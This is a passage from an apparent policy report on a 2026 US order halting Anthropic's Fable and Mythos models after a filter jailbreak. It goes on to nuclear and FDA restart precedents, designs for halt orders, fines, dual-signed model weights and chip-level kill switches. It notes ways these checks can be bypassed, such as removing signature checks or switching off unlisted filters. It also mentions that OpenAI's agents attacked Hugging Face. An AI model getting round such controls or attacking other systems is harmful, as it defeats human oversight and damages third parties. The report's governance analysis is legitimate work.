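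David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side, writing that the flaw let users of the consumer model reach Mythos's full hacking abilities. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). Digital Today reported that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings before the order. Officials were already uneasy because a foreign telecom company that they linked to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says it cut off the company's access when asked.

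Some of this conflict comes from the deadline. Anthropic could hardly have built and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so "fix it or withdraw it" meant withdrawing it, at least for a while. Anthropic's evidence about how serious the flaw was is more specific than the government's, since it named models that others can test. But the company had an obvious interest in showing that the flaw was minor. Weaker models could match Fable on one demonstration even if the same trick would let Fable do far more on a harder target. Anthropic says the trick exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the government has published nothing that would let outsiders check.

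Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether officials had agreed to the release. Anthropic says it had explicit government approval for Fable, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), while an administration official complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A formal approval would at least have left a document showing whether officials had agreed.

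The conditions for ending the halt were just as unclear. According to press accounts during the talks, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Anthropic delivered a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the case for a worldwide halt looks weaker.

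Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond the flaw. According to the June 30 letter, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman described for Reuters, it agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change." In its announcement, Anthropic offered officials early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

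Some of these are sensible steps for a developer. But providing computing power for government research has little to do with one faulty filter, and a company whose best products are offline can't easily refuse.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a transaction that didn't require one before. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

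Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the worry about hacking, but it doesn't obviously justify cutting off Canadians.

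A more basic problem is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on the company's servers, and the user receives only text. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that access to a capability crosses the border, rather than possession of a technology. For foreigners inside the United States, the government relies on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The dispute is over whether answering a prompt "releases" the model.

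BIS's own record suggests that it has no power over remote access. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, is not an export. In 2016 it added that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had it.

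The government's best argument is distillation, which needs only a model's answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a close parallel that counts against it. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has another theory, that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers.

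The critics have the better legal argument about ordinary users, but the government's case is stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights, because those employees have access to the technology itself.

Congress hasn't resolved this, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has moved away from listing models in its public rules. In November 2026, its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded a Biden administration rule that would have put model weights on the control list. The new rule limits Chinese companies' use of rented computing power through licenses for the chips, which are physical goods. Another halt like the one in June would probably need another private letter.

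### No interagency review

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter doesn't require their formal sign-off.

That fairly describes how such letters usually work, but it may not apply to this one. The power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies has its own interagency and public notice process. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four House members had already asked whether the department followed that process. A rule designed for a letter about one shipment of chips also seems too light for withdrawing a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of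 millions of people could use.

Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review process.

No court ruled on whether any of this was legal. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company with software developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23 (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). It dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Export law exempts the department from the usual court review of agency decisions, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated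 the Constitution, and few judges could decide such a case in 18 days.

### Restarting Davis-Besse

The NRC has a published procedure for restarting a nuclear reactor after a shutdown over poor performance. Its best-known use was at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio owned by FirstEnergy.

In August 2001, the NRC warned operators about cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lids of some reactors, and asked the plants at highest risk to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran one of these plants, wanted to wait for its next refueling shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002. In March, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector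 general later found that officials had agreed to wait largely to spare the company money.

The restart took two years and went through five steps:

1. **Cause.** FirstEnergy had to explain the corrosion and also why its staff had missed it for years. It concluded that managers had put production ahead of safety.
2. **Corrective list.** A special NRC panel published a restart checklist in August 2002. It covered the damaged lid, other safety equipment, maintenance programs, and the performance of managers and staff.
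3. **Inspections.** NRC inspectors checked the items one by one. The work turned up other faults, including emergency pumps that debris could have damaged. In December 2003, inspectors judged that the plant's operators still weren't ready.
4. **Public meetings.** The panel regularly met the company in public near the plant and took questions from residents.
5. **Decision.** The panel made a recommendation, and the NRC's regional administrator approved the restart on March 8, 2004, after consulting headquarters. FirstEnergy had to pay for yearly outside assessments for the next five years.

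The NRC sent FirstEnergy a letter recording the company's promise not to restart Davis-Besse without approval, but never formally ordered the plant to stay shut. Lutnick's letters recorded promises from Anthropic in much the same way, but only the NRC published its letter and the checklist, so anyone could see what FirstEnergy still had to do.

A two-year halt would outlast most AI models, but much of that time was spent replacing the reactor's lid and repairing other equipment, and software needs no comparable repairs. The first step is the most worth copying. OpenAI resumed testing without finding the cause of an outage, and its agents attacked Hugging Face soon afterwards.

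### Clinical holds

The FDA stops drug trials with an order called a clinical hold. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the agency first tries to settle the problem with the company. It can then impose the hold by phone if it identifies the trials and briefly explains why, but it must send a full written explanation within 30 days. A hold can also be partial, for example by stopping only the highest dose.

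The company then sends a "complete response," which must address every problem the FDA listed. The FDA must answer within 30 days, either by lifting the hold or by explaining what is still wrong. The trial can't resume until the FDA agrees, even if the answer is late.

An AI authority could copy nearly all of this with shorter deadlines, but it shouldn't follow the FDA in leaving companies to announce their own holds. That is tolerable for a trial with 40 volunteers, but not for an AI model that millions of people may rely on.

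| | Anthropic's models | Davis-Besse | Clinical hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason the authority gave | None in the letter | Published inspection findings | A brief reason at once, details within 30 days |
| Conditions for restart | Private negotiations | A public checklist | The problems the FDA lists |
| Who approves the restart | The Commerce Secretary | The NRC's regional administrator | The FDA division in charge of the trial |
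| Deadline for an answer | None | None | 30 days after a complete response |
| Length of the halt | 18 days | About two years | Varies |

The Commerce Department acted quickly. An authority with better rules could easily have taken longer, and Anthropic might not have welcomed the paperwork.

### What a halt order should contain

Rozenshtein's main complaint about the June episode, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), is that the government showed it could switch off a frontier model without any standard for when to do so. The letter from the four House members is a good guide to what was missing. Among other things, they asked what the evidence was, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction and who would decide. A halt order could answer those questions in advance,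 under six headings:

1. **The finding.** The order describes what the model did, how officials know, and how much worse it is than what people can already do with other tools. Anthropic has proposed rating a jailbreak on the ability it adds, the range of attacks it helps with, the effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. On such a scale, Anthropic and the NSA could at least have identified where they disagreed.
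2. **The scope.** The order names the models, users and functions it covers. The June flaw was in Fable's filters, so officials could have asked Anthropic to block every request about software flaws while it built a better filter, and left Mythos with its vetted partners.
3. **The duration.** A first order, issued on preliminary evidence, lapses after 14 days unless officials renew it with fuller reasons.
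4. **The conditions for restart.** These have to be testable and related to the finding. "No jailbreaks" is impossible to meet, but "blocks at least 99% of attempts with the reported technique" is not.
5. **The decision.** A named official answers within five working days of the developer's complete response, after CAISI or another laboratory has tested the fix. A refusal lists what is still missing.
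6. **The appeal.** Someone who did not sign the order reviews it within days, and the model stays off in the meantime. A petition under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would go to the Secretary who gave the order.

Even under the fourth heading, a test can reject a filter that meets the condition. Showing a 99% success rate takes about 300 attempts without a miss, as with the hidden copies in a shutdown drill. A filter that misses only one attempt in 200, half the rate the condition allows, would fail that test about 78% of the time. The order should therefore set a larger test that permits a few misses, or let the developer repair the filter and try again.

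Officials wouldn't have to write all this while an attack is under way. As with a clinical hold, they could start the halt with a phone call and a one-page notice, then issue the full order within three days. If they couldn't explain their reasons by then, the halt should end.

### Secret evidence

Officials often have good reasons to keep the evidence secret. A description of a jailbreak teaches people how to use it, and a report that a foreign agency is misusing a model may expose the spy who learned of it.

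For the first kind of secret, the question is mainly when to disclose it. The developer needs the details immediately, because it has to reproduce a flaw to repair it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and it had to work out for itself which report had led to the order. The public can wait, as it commonly does for software flaws, which security researchers keep private until the maker has had time to fix them, often 90 days. Anthropic's filter now blocks the technique in nearly all cases, so the government has little reason left to withhold its assessment of the technique.

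Classified intelligence is harder to share. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence behind the order and let it respond. An AI law could adopt the same rule, and also let employees or lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence and a judge read it in private. In an emergency, these steps could come after the model is shut off.

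Judges may still disagree about how much the government has to show. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon over being labeled a supply-chain risk, a judge called the government's record "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A divided appeals panel in Washington later sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. If an independent laboratory had tested the flaw itself, judges would have better evidence than either side's word.

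### Users cut off overnight

Legion told the court that losing the two models had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion had good reason to use such strong terms because it was suing the government, and it could still use Anthropic's older models. But some of the harm from the June halt was unnecessary. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, so the order stopped some work that might have shown how dangerous they were. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included people the company needed for the repair. Lutnick didn't exempt them until June 26, and then only for Mythos.

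Every halt order should let people keep testing and repairing the model under tight security. When the FDA stops a drug trial, patients normally come off the drug, but the agency can let them continue if stopping would be more dangerous. Hospitals and network defenders could get a comparable exemption if they had no adequate substitute for the halted model.

Advance notice of a halt would help everyone else prepare, but it would also give attackers a reason to act sooner. The authority could instead stop the dangerous function immediately for everyone without an exemption and let the rest of the model run for another three days, so that customers could save their work and move to an older version. If the developer can't separate the dangerous function from the rest, or if the model is attacking other systems, the whole model has to stop at once.

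A government that foreign customers didn't elect can also cut them off. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. An American law can't remove that worry, but it could require that allied governments receive the finding at the same time as the developer. They could then run their own tests, as aviation regulators abroad did before letting the 737 MAX fly again.

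## Enforcing the second signature

In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline within hours of a letter that threatened criminal and civil penalties. A developer waiting for approval of a new model loses money every day, so some developers will break the rule if that costs them less than waiting.

### Fines and the gain from an early release

American proposals usually set the fine at $1 million. The U.S. Senate text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill makes that the minimum for each day, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged high enough to "bite even the sector's largest companies." A House draft from June 2026 set a maximum of $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California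 State Assembly analysis.

That is no longer true. Anthropic and OpenAI each take in $1 million in less than eight minutes. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the quarter ending September 30, 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion in September, which is about $192 million a day.

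Suppose a developer has revenue of $200 million a day. Its new model would add 15% to that, and half of the increase would go on computing and other costs, leaving $15 million a day in profit. The authority needs 30 days to review the model. A competitor's next model will end the advantage on the same date whether or not the developer waits, so releasing without approval gains the developer 30 more days of that profit.

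| Daily fine | Profit from 30 extra days | Total fines | Result of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $450 million | $30 million | Gain of $420 million |
| $20 million | $450 million | $600 million | Loss of $150 million |

The larger fine is the maximum for defying a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The smaller fine would deter this developer only if the new model added less than 1% to its revenue.

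Even a fine of $20 million a day doesn't reliably deter a developer. If its lawyers put the chance of having to pay below 75%, the developer can expect to profit from breaking the rule. An early release may also win customers who stay. If they bring in another $3 million a day for the following 100 days, the total gain rises to $750 million, more than the fines.

A fine tied to revenue grows with the company. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly turnover equals about 11 days' revenue, which is $2.19 billion for this developer. That is well above the profit from using an unapproved model for 30 days, but after 146 days the profit would exceed the fine. A law could charge a percentage of revenue at the start and a further percentage for each day the violation continues. It would also need a fixed minimum, because a laboratory may have no revenue.

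### Court orders, prison and lost contracts

A judge can keep increasing the penalties for defying a court order and can jail the people responsible. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the attorney general could get such an order by showing only that someone had broken, or was about to break, an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. The court would then have to order compliance, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. Being able to act before a violation matters most for model weights, because no order can recall them once they are published.

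The developer couldn't defend itself in that case by arguing that a final emergency order was wrong. It would have to bring a separate lawsuit and obey the order in the meantime unless the judge suspended it.

Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, less than the model earns in the example. But anyone who willfully broke the order, or willfully directed someone else to, could also go to prison for up to ten years, a penalty executives can't pass on to shareholders. Prosecutors would have to prove willfulness, however, which is much harder if the company honestly thought its update was too small to need approval.

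The government can also stop buying from a developer. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that it might suffer "material revenue losses" as a result, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, and Anthropic earned more revenue in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. Losing federal contracts is therefore probably a weak deterrent for a developer with many private customers.

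Excluding a developer from government contracts is also a power that is easy to misuse, since the dispute with Anthropic wasn't about approving a release. A law that creates an approval gate should allow the government to exclude a developer only after a court has found a violation, and only until the developer complies.

### Signed weights

All these penalties are easier to impose if a digital signature can settle whether the authority approved a model. The signer runs each of the model's files through a formula that produces a short number, called a hash. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. The signer then signs the list of hashes with a secret number, called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the list and whether the files still match it, but can't use that key to forge a signature.

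Companies already sign models this way, but with only one signature. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for signing models of any size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Contributors include people at Google, Meta and Microsoft (OpenSSF, 2025). NVIDIA uses the group's standard to sign each model version, with one signature covering the weights, configuration files and related files.

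An approval gate would add the authority's signature to the same list. The serving system, which loads the weights onto chips and answers users' requests, would load a model only if both signatures matched.

The signatures protect only what is on the list. If the list includes the weights but not the filters, the developer can switch off a filter and both signatures will still match. Developers also compress weights to run a model more cheaply, which changes the files, so the signatures no longer match. A draft standard that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force also covers compressed weights. The authority would need to sign every version the developer intends to run, preferably after testing it, because compression can slightly change a model's behavior.

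A bigger weakness is that the developer's own engineers run the serving system and could remove the check, so it can't stop a determined cheat. It does prevent accidents, such as an employee loading the wrong version. It also helps prosecutors, because removing a signature check is much better evidence of willfulness than misjudging an update. Inspectors could make cheating riskier by comparing the hashes on a random sample of servers with the approved list.

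### An update and a rollback

An update that needs approval would go through five steps:

1. The developer puts the weights, standing instructions, filters and tools on one list and signs it.
2. The authority computes the hashes itself from the files it tests. This guards against the mistake the FAA made with the 737 MAX, when it relied on an outdated description.
3. If the authority approves the update, it signs the same list along with any conditions, such as an expiry date.
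4. The serving system checks both signatures and the date, and loads the update on a few servers before the rest.
5. The developer keeps the previous version and its signatures ready.

Some safety fixes should go ahead without approval, but a computer can check only who signed a new filter, not whether it is stricter than the old one. One solution is to run the filters one after another and allow each one only to block answers. The developer could then add a filter with only its own signature, because an extra filter can't let through anything that the approved ones block. Removing or replacing an approved filter would still require both signatures.

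An emergency rollback is shorter:

1. The developer stops the faulty version, which takes no signature.
2. The serving system loads an earlier version from a list of approved fallbacks. Both parties have already signed it, so nobody has to approve it again.
3. The developer tells the authority the same day.
4. The authority marks the faulty version as withdrawn, and serving systems no longer load it.

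Phones often block the installation of older software because attackers often reinstall versions with known flaws. Old AI models can have known flaws too, so the authority should keep the list of fallbacks short and review it whenever it approves a new version.

### Chips that need a license

Chips could enforce the authority's decision even against the company that owns them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a license that is a temporary digital password unlocking a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows down until the operator gets a new license.

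*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a detailed design in which each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each responsible for a simple but essential part of the chip's work. A block generates a random number and sends it to the license issuer. The issuer signs a license for that number alone, so nobody can reuse an old license. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work.

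Ten thousand of these blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100 chip. To use the chip without a license, a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. But this is still a proposal, and Petrie leaves open who should decide on licenses.

Existing chips might be able to use licenses after an update to their built-in software, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A regulator could deliver the license on a physical drive to a data center with no internet connection. But the paper leaves open whether current chips can protect a secret key from someone with physical access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that tamper-resistant hardware will be more robust but slower to develop.

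Chipmakers would also have to cooperate. In August 2025, NVIDIA publicly rejected kill switches in chips, arguing that they would help hackers. The objection is serious because anyone who stole the issuer's key could issue unlimited licenses, and anyone who destroyed it could disable the chips.

Licenses of this kind control computation rather than models, so a licensed chip could run an unapproved model unless the issuer made renewal depend on reliable reports of what the chip was running.

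| Part | Status | What people would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a model's files | In use, with one signature | The signer keeps the key secret, and the list is complete |
| Loading only models with two signatures | Possible with existing methods, but no US law requires it | The operator leaves the check switched on |
| Licenses on existing chips | Proposed | The chip's built-in software and secret key resist tampering |
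| Security blocks in new chips | Proposed | The manufacturer adds no secret way in, and the issuer protects its keys and uses them fairly |

### What a signature can't do

A signature shows that the authority approved a file, not that the model is safe. Both signatures will still match if the tests missed a dangerous ability. Google (2023), an early supporter of model signing, conceded that a signature "cannot answer every question" users have about a model. Sharif's draft leaves out all checks of model behavior.

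Signatures also don't stop someone from running stolen or published weights on other machines, using a serving system that doesn't check for signatures. Licensed chips would help only if that person couldn't get unlicensed ones, and the chips already in use need no license.

### Lost and withheld keys

If the authority loses its key or doesn't use it, a repaired model can't get its second signature. Something as ordinary as a government shutdown could cause this, because there may be nobody at work to sign. The US government shut down for 43 days in late 2025.

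The danger is greater with licensed chips. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the issuer's keys would disable the chips permanently, and recommends encrypted backups in several places. Using a key would require several independent parties to act together, which is meant to prevent theft. Petrie's main design also wires the public key into the chip so that an attacker can't replace it, but then the owner can't replace it either if the private key is lost.

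The blocks start with an allowance of zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a data center that lost power while the issuer was unavailable couldn't restart any model, including an approved one.

Longer licenses give people time to restore contact. Petrie suggests making them last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. But a chip with a seven-day license could keep running for up to a week after the authority decided to stop it, so refusing to renew it would be too slow in an emergency.

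A design can always allow a developer to stop a model and return to an approved version if it follows four rules:

1. Stopping a model never requires a key or a license.
2. At least one fallback version has an approval that lasts until the authority withdraws it, even if all newer approvals expire. If the authority has lost its key and the fallback turns out to be dangerous, it can still issue an ordinary written halt order.
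3. The developer and the authority each keep a recovery key offline, which they can use only to name a replacement for a lost key. Serving systems have to accept the replacement.
4. Licensed chips can run the fallback without a current license. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions, and running the fallback could be one of them. The chip would have to recognize the approved files, which Petrie's simple blocks can't do, so some backup servers may need ordinary chips.

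If the authority has its key but refuses to sign a repair, the developer should be able to challenge the refusal in court. The developer can't install the retrained weights in the meantime, so customers may have to use an older model.

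## Choosing who signs and guarding against capture

An official who holds the authority's key can approve a bad model or refuse a sound one, and outsiders often can't tell why. A single authority can fail in three ways. It can serve the industry, because it wants the industry to grow or because its staff hope to work there. It can serve the government of the day, by clearing models from friendly companies and delaying those from critics. Or it can depend on developers for knowledge and staff, so that even honest officials repeat what the companies tell them.

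A remedy for one failure can make another worse. Officials whom the president can't fire may find it easier to please the industry, and a ban on hiring from AI companies leaves fewer candidates who understand the models. The best evidence on these tradeoffs comes from nuclear power.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how these duties came into conflict within two years. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an unusually complex design, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts concluded that nobody knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there safely.

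While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing about plans to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to Congress only in confidence. On August 2, the commissioners voted three to one to grant a permit, on condition that the company resolve the doubts before operating the reactor. One of the majority, Harold Vance, admitted that they would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program." Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

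None of this required corruption, because Congress was pressing the AEC to get reactors built and threatening to make the agency build them itself if private companies didn't. Walker and Wellock write that officials found it easier to assume someone would solve the safety problems than to assume someone would build the reactors.

Congress considered splitting the AEC at the time, but the responsible committee's staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead, a 1957 law required the AEC to publish its experts' reports and hold public hearings on reactor applications. Congress split the agency in 1974, when both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted it, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and another agency took over promotion.

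The split made it harder for promoters to overrule the safety staff, but safety problems continued. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years later, and in 2001 NRC officials let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep running largely to save its owner money.

American AI policy is close to repeating the AEC's design. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business grow. The FRONTIER Act would give that department power to license verifiers and halt models. The June 2026 halt shows that Commerce can be tough on a company, but a department that wants American AI to sell abroad will often have a reason to approve.

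### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the 2011 disaster, Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which interviewed 1,167 people. It found that the agency and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi. The agency had told operators that they needn't plan for a total loss of power because one was unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification.

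The commission blamed a lack of expertise for the agency's capture. The agency let operators apply rules voluntarily, and it failed to pass on measures that the US had ordered at its own plants after the September 11 attacks. The commission thought those measures might have prevented the accident. Its chairman also blamed Japanese habits of obedience and groupism, which would make the case less relevant elsewhere, but the AEC had much the same conflict of interest in a very different culture.

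In September 2012, Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The law restricts its staff from returning to ministries with that role. In 2014, the new authority absorbed the technical organization that had supported its predecessor, which gave it more in-house experts.

The authority first refused to let a reactor restart in November 2024, because it couldn't rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga plant. It looks much more independent than its predecessor, but it still faces pressure. In February 2023, it voted four to one for new rules that fitted the government's plan to run some reactors beyond 60 years. The dissenter, geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that neither new science nor safety required the change. A commissioner who voted in favor complained about having to meet an outside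 deadline.

### Presidential control of the NRC

In the US, recent pressure has come from the White House. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant rules for White House review, and in June he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner. A White House spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction."

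Three serving officials later said anonymously that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, according to Camacho's *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026). The Energy Department promotes nuclear power, so its influence partly undoes the 1974 split. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that an Energy Department lawyer had spoken of the NRC "rubber-stamping" reactors that the Energy and Defense departments had already cleared. Wright objected. Another person familiar with the meeting said the lawyer had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time.

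The administration argues that regulation has stifled nuclear power for decades and that its changes, including 18-month deadlines for reactor reviews, will get plants built. But the added layer of review has delayed some work. NRC commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, and it was still at the White House in February 2026. The agency had also lost more than a tenth of its staff in a year.

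So far, this is evidence of lost independence rather than of unsafe reactors. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power, argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this isn't necessarily a problem. Richard Meserve, a former NRC chairman, told E&E News in *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership* that if the White House controls the NRC, people will reasonably ask whether politics has influenced a safety decision, even if it hasn't. An AI authority would face the same suspicion whenever it cleared a model from a company that had supported the president.

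### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court took away the usual legal protection for independent regulators. By law, the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Trump fired one member, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming any of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices held that the restriction violated the Constitution and overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld it.

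Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president. Because the president answers to voters for how officials use that power, he must be able to dismiss those officials. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility." This is a serious argument against having several signatories, since each can blame the others for a disaster. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that some decisions should depend on expertise and the public good as well as on who is in office.

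The Court did not decide whether the new rule covers bodies that exercise no executive power. In a separate case the same day, it protected a governor of the Federal Reserve. An authority that can refuse or halt a model would almost certainly fall under the rule, because it enforces a law against private companies. The president could then fire its head at any time, whatever term the statute set.

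### Favor and punishment in AI

Critics on the left and right say the 2026 AI arrangement already gives a president this kind of power. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. They could also hold up one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026). Londoño dislikes formal licensing too, but thinks it would at least come with published reasons and a right of appeal.

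Neither critic documents a case in which officials cleared a model as a favor, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the June controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the government has not published its framework, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice such a favor.

The evidence of punishment is stronger. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon argued it should be able to use Claude in any way it deemed lawful. There is a good argument for that position, since voters choose the government that runs the military but don't choose the military's suppliers. But a customer who can't get the terms it wants can buy from someone else. The label went much further by threatening to shut Anthropic's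 products out of other defense contractors' work.

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects. She wrote that neither the Constitution nor the statute permits "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views," according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She also found that officials had misread the statute and skipped required procedures, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

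Lin paused the ruling for seven days so that the government could appeal. Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael then announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk," according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. In a parallel case over a related designation, a divided appeals panel in Washington later sided with the Pentagon. Even if Anthropic ultimately wins, it might not regain the Pentagon as a customer, because Lin's ruling doesn't oblige the department to use its technology, and by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, MeriTalk reported.

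The case was about military purchasing, and no court has found that the June halt was retaliation, but the case is still a warning for anyone designing an approval gate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of arrogance, which made the motive easier to prove. An official with power over releases could punish a company much less openly by asking for another test before approving a model.

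### Developers and the rules

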